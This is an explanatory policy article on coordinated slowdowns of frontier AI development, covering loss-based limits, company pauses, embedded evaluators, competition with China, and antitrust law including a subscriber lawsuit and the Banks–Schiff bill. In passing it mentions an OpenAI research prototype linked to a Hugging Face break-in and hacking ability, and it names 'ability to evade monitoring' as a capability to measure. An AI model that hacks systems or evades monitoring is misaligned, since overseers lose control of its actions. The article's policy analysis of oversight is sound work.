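If developers had agreed not to let loss fall below 0.89, OpenAI would have had to hold back GPT-4.5 but could have released o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. A loss limit would have the same problem with Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

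Second, a developer can raise or lower the number without changing its model's capabilities, for instance by altering the format of the test. Third, a limit on loss would encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warned "may be a more dangerous path."

The companies' figures also aren't comparable, because each company tests its models on its own code. A company with repetitive code would get a lower loss from the same model. Kaplan says outsiders can compare how fast the two curves fall but not their levels, so a limit of 0.7 would mean different things at OpenAI and Anthropic. An outside evaluator could fix this by testing every company's models on the same secret text, but that wouldn't solve the problem of reinforcement learning.

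Kaplan's objections defeat a limit based on loss alone, but by his own account, OpenAI's Pachocki wanted limits based on "loss and other measurements." Kaplan would also combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. The two companies therefore disagree mainly about how much weight to give each measure. They would still have to agree on where to set the limit, which is harder.

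Both companies also gave up some secrecy to have this argument. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, and Kaplan then released Anthropic's figures. This suggests that rivals can share some sensitive information before anyone requires them to.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did alone

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. In August it suspended some training because of Astra's hacking ability. Altman and Brockman later disclosed another pause, in September, which covered training and evaluation of the company's top models. They wrote that it came at "a real competitive cost," but named no outside body that could verify such steps, according to The Rupture Brief.

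Anthropic announced its own delay on November 30. It had planned to start pretraining its next models in November and will now wait until January at the earliest. It wants to use the extra six weeks or more to improve the models' alignment and protect their weights from theft. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no incident caused the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers for detecting misuse. More than 100 technical employees were moving to alignment, security and safeguards work, joining dozens who had already moved.

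Anthropic also began a smaller version of the rule it wants from Congress. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research to improve future ones. If the new model doubled the speed of research, this would delay the next one by only seven days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) also reports that Amodei calls the policy an experiment and says the period may grow longer. He wants 60 to 90 days for all developers, and the difference roughly indicates how much less a company will do alone.

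These steps show that a developer can stop some work without an agreement. But OpenAI paused in September and Anthropic postponed its training in November, so each gave the other time to advance while it waited. If they had stopped for the same six weeks, neither would have lost time to the other, though both might have lost some to Google. The day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for the progress of its Gemini models.

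### Who would check?

When a company announces a slowdown, its rivals have to take its word because they can't see whether it has slowed down. Nolan reports that experts think no developer can credibly slow down alone, and that the labs want a neutral, government-backed arrangement that holds everyone to the same rules at the same time.

Amodei's answer is embedded evaluators, who work inside a company somewhat as banking supervisors do. Anthropic plans to admit evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. It has also published measurements for them to monitor. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company can oversee AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

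The last of these could be especially useful because a large training run needs a lot of computing power for a long time. An evaluator who can see where chips are running should therefore notice a run that breaks a pause. Progress that comes from a clever idea would be much harder to spot.

This answer is good but partial, because it needs every important competitor to take part. Anthropic's evaluators can reassure OpenAI about Anthropic, but they give Anthropic no information about OpenAI. The September accord's call for an outside auditor partly fills this gap. But an auditor who checks safety controls periodically may not see enough to confirm that a company has kept a new model out of its research for 90 days.

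### Commercial pressure

Amodei wrote that "a six-week delay is very substantial" in this race because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would erase nearly half of a three-month lead.

His longstanding remedy is a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a good practice and others copy it to compete for staff and customers. He tells new recruits to let the companies they rejected know which responsible practice brought them to Anthropic, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. Employees do have some influence. Many people at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies can no longer safely release their strongest internal models, and some want to stop training new ones, according to Axios reporting that VandeHei and Allen cite.

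But setting an example for rivals works best for practices that require little sacrifice. Amodei concedes that leading gives a company more influence but also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore encouraging its rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety. He adds that the company could set a good example from second place. Amodei partly agrees, but says the effect would be weaker.

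Dave Karpf, a critic of the industry's self-regulation, questions whether Amodei should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors in September, had been profitable for two straight quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A rule that slowed every developer equally would tend to preserve that lead. The six-week delay weakens this suspicion because it disadvantages only Anthropic, but it doesn't answer Karpf's main question about who should decide. Amodei now mostly agrees with his critics on that question. He wrote in November that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

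### Would the rules shut out small companies?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," meaning that powerful companies get the rules written in their favor. He wrote that the requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb," especially when those labs sell a single family of models. He thinks such rules would not work for the many small, customized models that businesses are adopting.

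A serious objection to a law that covers every model is that compliance would take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it, while a startup with $20 million in revenue would spend all of it.

The objection is much weaker against a law limited to frontier models. The risk assessments Amodei proposes would apply when a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, which few small companies do. California already exempts smaller developers from its heaviest duties, and Congress could copy that. Amodei, as quoted by Mowshowitz, also says that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that compliance shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted the law mainly for protection would have reason to ask for the opposite.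 The law's actual effect will depend on the wording Congress passes.

Exempting small models has a drawback. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about these models, especially those that anyone can download and customize, because they may end up with few guardrails.

### Rivals in China

A law that bound every American developer would still not bind Chinese ones. Amodei shares the common fear that a halt would give the lead to an authoritarian state. He wants to keep strict export controls on China and supports three bills in Congress for that purpose. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei also argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

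That is plausible for a delay of weeks but less convincing for the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September. If Chinese models are only 90 days behind, as estimates in the Reuters report on cryptography research suggest, a one-year slowdown would last four times as long as the lead and would erase it unless export controls held Chinese developers back by a similar amount.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes a more radical approach. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require a deal with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and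 China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

Lifland's plan depends on China treating the pause as a sign of good faith rather than a chance to catch up. With a lead of about 90 days, American negotiators would have little time to find out how China was treating it. Amodei's plan risks less at the start, but without a deal with China it may not allow enough time for the research he wants.

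Neither plan has much support from the White House. In early October, President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with President Xi, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The administration did take steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could warn one country about an accident in the other, but it can't confirm that either has slowed down. Hassabis has endorsed British Prime Minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI.

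## Does antitrust law prevent developers from agreeing on safety?

Antitrust law, which protects competition between companies, helps explain why Dario Amodei called some forms of joint pacing "legally challenging." In the United States, developers can probably exchange warnings and agree on how to test a model. Agreeing to withhold models or slow training is much riskier legally, because it resembles a cartel's promise to produce less. Lawyers disagree about whether developers need an exemption, and Congress has not passed the leading proposal for one.

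### What counts as an illegal agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade." Companies can violate it without signing anything. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes a Justice Department manual that describes the offense as an "agreement, understanding or meeting of the minds" between competitors. A company that decides by itself to slow down doesn't violate section 1, even if it hopes its rivals will follow.

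Courts judge agreements between competitors in two main ways. They treat agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output as illegal "per se," whatever the companies' reasons, because such agreements nearly always harm competition. For most other agreements, courts apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the benefits for competition against the harm.

Courts sometimes apply the rule of reason to limits on output too. They may do so if they have little experience with that kind of arrangement, or if the product couldn't exist without cooperation. Sports teams, for example, have to agree on the rules of the game before they can sell tickets to it.

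The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can bring antitrust cases. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. If a court found that an illegal slowdown had made a subscription worth $1 less per month to 10 million people for six months, their losses would be $60 million and the companies would owe $180 million.

### Why safety is a weak defense

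The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from competing on price for a project, and the society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Congress had already decided that competition produces better results, and the Court would not let an industry argue that it was an exception.

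The decision is a problem for AI developers because their best argument for slowing down is that competition makes AI dangerous. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI, since the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who aren't the developers' customers. But a bridge collapse can also kill people who didn't hire the engineer, so a court might not accept the distinction.

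Courts are more lenient about standards. A common standard can increase competition by helping buyers compare products, and it usually leaves companies free to compete in meeting it. The engineers' rule, in contrast, directly banned a form of competition.

Standards can also exclude rivals. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting with their supporters to keep plastic conduit out of a safety code. The Supreme Court refused to shield them from antitrust liability. It said that safety standards can benefit competition when they are based on expert judgment and set through procedures that keep self-interested members from biasing them. A 2004 federal law requires courts to judge qualifying standards organizations under the rule of reason, but this guarantee doesn't cover the companies that take part in them.

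### Four agreements, from safest to riskiest

Sharing information about threats carries the least antitrust risk. A plaintiff would argue that rivals learn from the exchange how advanced each other's next model is, and so can compete less hard. If several developers cut off the same customer at once, that customer might also allege a boycott. The developers would answer that they share technical details of attacks, not prices or launch plans, and that this helps each of them sell a safer product.

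Companies are cautious even here. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) cites testimony about distillation by Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum. Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs, which Chinese developers have done on a large scale with American models. Meserole said that the Forum's members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" to even discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. He represents companies that want legal protection, but his account is specific, and these companies would gain from stopping distillation.

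Agreeing on a common test also carries fairly little legal risk. A plaintiff would argue that the largest developers chose a test that favors their own models or is too expensive for a startup. The developers would answer that anybody can take the test, that customers can compare the results, and that each company still decides what to release. This defense is stronger if independent experts write the test. The draft scale for rating jailbreaks is this kind of agreement, since it doesn't commit Anthropic's partners to any response to a given score.

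The risk rises sharply if developers also agree not to release a model that fails. A plaintiff would argue that this restricts output, because customers would lose a model that at least one company wanted to sell, and would ask the court to condemn it per se. The developers would compare the agreement to a product safety standard, because it would block only models with a specific dangerous ability, and a company could release its model after fixing the problem.

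An agreement's design affects its antitrust risk. Felstead's 2025 paper discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which, when one developer's model fails a test, other developers also pause work on similar models. In one version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor. Felstead finds this easier to defend under antitrust law than a direct agreement between companies, but one company's failed test would still stop its competitors' work. By the same reasoning, a rule that held back only the model that failed would carry even less antitrust risk.

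An agreement to slow training is the riskiest of the four. It would delay safe models along with dangerous ones, and a plaintiff could say that its whole purpose is to give customers better products later. The developers would reply that courts have no experience with this kind of agreement and should hear the reasons for it. They might add that an AI disaster would destroy the market. Even under the rule of reason, their defense would be close to the argument that the engineers lost.

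Developers also can't easily reduce the legal risk without making a slowdown less effective. As Felstead points out, a pause works better if the companies make firm commitments, check on each other and punish cheating. All of these would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

Real cases can be harder to classify. A plaintiff could call Anthropic and OpenAI's joint statement on cryptography an agreement to make their products less capable, because both companies are adding safeguards against new attacks. The companies could reply that each consulted the government and that their customers have little legitimate use for such attacks, though security researchers might dispute the second point.

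### European competition law

European law would probably give similar answers. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, as well as "concerted practices," a looser form of coordination. It explicitly exempts agreements that promote technical progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, provided the restriction is necessary and substantial competition remains. A 2023 regulation exempts many joint research agreements, but generally not those that limit output.

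In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The carmakers had met for legitimate technical talks. An agreement between AI developers would instead aim to make products safer, but like the carmakers' agreement, it could restrict technical development.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

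On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in federal court in Northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs allege most of the coordination happened on September 12, when Amodei published his essay on pacing and the other leaders replied in support. They allege that it began with the employees' statement in July.

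The plaintiffs claim that they get less for their money if AI improves more slowly than it would have under competition. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also fears AI that humans can't control, but he argues that private agreements between profit-seeking companies are the wrong way to prevent it.

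In December 2026 the case was less than three months old, too recent to have reached trial. If the companies ask the judge to dismiss it, the judge will assume the alleged facts are true and decide whether they plausibly describe an illegal agreement.

The plaintiffs can cite *Interstate Circuit v. United States*, a 1939 case about film distributors. The Supreme Court held that competitors can conspire by knowingly accepting an invitation to join a common plan, even if they never negotiate with each other. The plaintiffs could argue that Amodei's essay was the invitation and the replies were the acceptance. Sam Altman's reply helps them a little, because he wrote that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin the work.

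The companies can cite *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), in which telephone subscribers accused regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The subscribers pointed to the phone companies' similar behavior and to one chief executive's public remark that competing in another company's territory wouldn't be right. The Supreme Court found this wasn't enough to support the claim, because each company could have had its own reasons for staying out.

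The companies seem to have the better argument on the public record. The replies to Amodei contained no specific terms, and Anthropic and OpenAI later proposed different limits and paused work at different times. Amodei had also asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations," which suggests the companies had not yet held those conversations. Private messages showing a shared plan would greatly strengthen the plaintiffs' case.

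The subscribers would also have to prove that they were harmed. Google and Anthropic both released new models in the fall, so the subscribers would need to show that better ones would have been released without the alleged agreement.

### Ways to make cooperation safer

| Remedy | What it could offer | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| New federal guidelines | A general account of which safety agreements the agencies would leave alone | Private plaintiffs and states can still sue |
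| A Justice Department review letter | The department's view of one planned agreement | It often takes months, and others can still sue |
| Government-run talks | A neutral host and a record of what the companies discussed | Little protection unless the law requires the result |
| A broader law on joint research | The rule of reason, and damages that aren't tripled | The current law excludes agreements that restrict output |
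| Permission from a state | Protection from federal antitrust law | The state must supervise the companies |
| The Banks–Schiff bill | An exemption for sharing information and for agreed delays | Congress hasn't passed it |

Guidelines would be the easiest to issue. The Justice Department and the FTC issued general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them as outdated in December 2024. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. The agencies have since asked the public about a replacement, and several think tanks want it to cover AI safety.

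The government has taken this approach before. In 2014 the two agencies announced that antitrust law did not prevent legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. Companies were still uncertain, so Congress passed an exemption 20 months later. The exemption is temporary, and banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups want cyber threat-sharing law renewed through defense authorization bill*.

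Amodei asked the government to mediate safety talks between developers, or at least allow them. The administration could promise not to sue, but that wouldn't bind private plaintiffs such as the subscribers. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court said informal approval from officials would not have protected oil companies that propped up prices together.

The distinction between a request and an order therefore matters. A company that obeys a binding order isn't conspiring with its rivals, even if they all receive the same one. If officials only request a slowdown and the companies then work out the terms together, a plaintiff could still call the result an agreement. Felstead thinks a law requiring every frontier developer to stop at certain danger thresholds would be the cleanest solution, but the least likely in the near term.

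*Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that states could legalize safety agreements between developers without action by Congress. Federal antitrust law generally doesn't apply to private conduct that a state has clearly authorized and actively supervises. Supervision is the harder requirement to meet, since California has no systematic way to check compliance even with its AI safety law, SB 53.

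### The Banks–Schiff bill

On July 23, U.S. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Banks's office, presents the bill as a defense against Chinese espionage, but the text also covers weapons development, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control over AI, and AI that improves itself in ways that make those dangers more likely.

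The bill would exempt two kinds of cooperation. Companies could exchange information and assistance to deal with a covered risk. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI, as long as they first notified the Justice Department of the risk and the planned restriction. All four agreements described above could qualify.

Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to wait 60 days before using a new model to build its successor. They would describe the danger of self-improvement in a notice to the Justice Department, and could then put the agreement into effect without waiting for approval. If subscribers sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. An internal email in which an employee welcomed the savings on computing power could hurt their defense. The Justice Department could also ask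 a court to stop the agreement, but it would have to show that the agreement was likely to increase the overall danger, perhaps by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

These are real safeguards, but the bill has gaps. It sets no maximum length for a delay, and it keeps the notices secret, so customers and smaller rivals might not know what the companies had agreed to. Only the section on sharing information explicitly withholds protection from price-fixing and market division. The section on delays relies instead on the requirement that safety be the exclusive purpose.

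The Senate bill, S. 5105, was referred to the Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup, *Establish the applicability of antitrust laws to the sharing of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The House version, H.R. 9914, went to the House Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup, *To establish the applicability of antitrust laws*, 2026). Gold reported in September that senators had at one point also secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill (*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026).

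### Do developers need an exemption?

Many antitrust specialists think the law does not prevent developers from agreeing on safety. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, collected experts' views on safety agreements between AI companies. Most opposed an antitrust exemption, though many wanted guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

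Other critics doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse." The Trump administration called it "moat-digging," or building barriers against competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would support an exemption for such powerful companies. Their suspicion is reasonable because a joint slowdown could save the leading developers a lot of money and protect their position.

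Ferguson questions the sincerity of companies that want both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption that would let them agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. But the two requests are compatible, because a company that wants a binding law might also want permission to act with its rivals until Congress passes one.

The critics are most convincing about shared warnings and common tests, which are probably legal already. Clear guidance might be enough to reassure the companies' lawyers. The critics are less convincing about agreements to withhold models or slow training. One of the Chamber's experts argued that the *Professional Engineers* decision may prevent agencies and courts from weighing safety against lost competition. If so, agency guidelines can't solve the problem, because they can't overrule the Supreme Court.

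Developers who wanted to slow down together would then need Congress to require or permit it. A requirement would bind the companies that don't want to slow down, while an exemption would help only those that do. This is a good argument for regulation. Another of the Chamber's experts preferred regulation on the grounds that the major developers had shown they don't put safety first.
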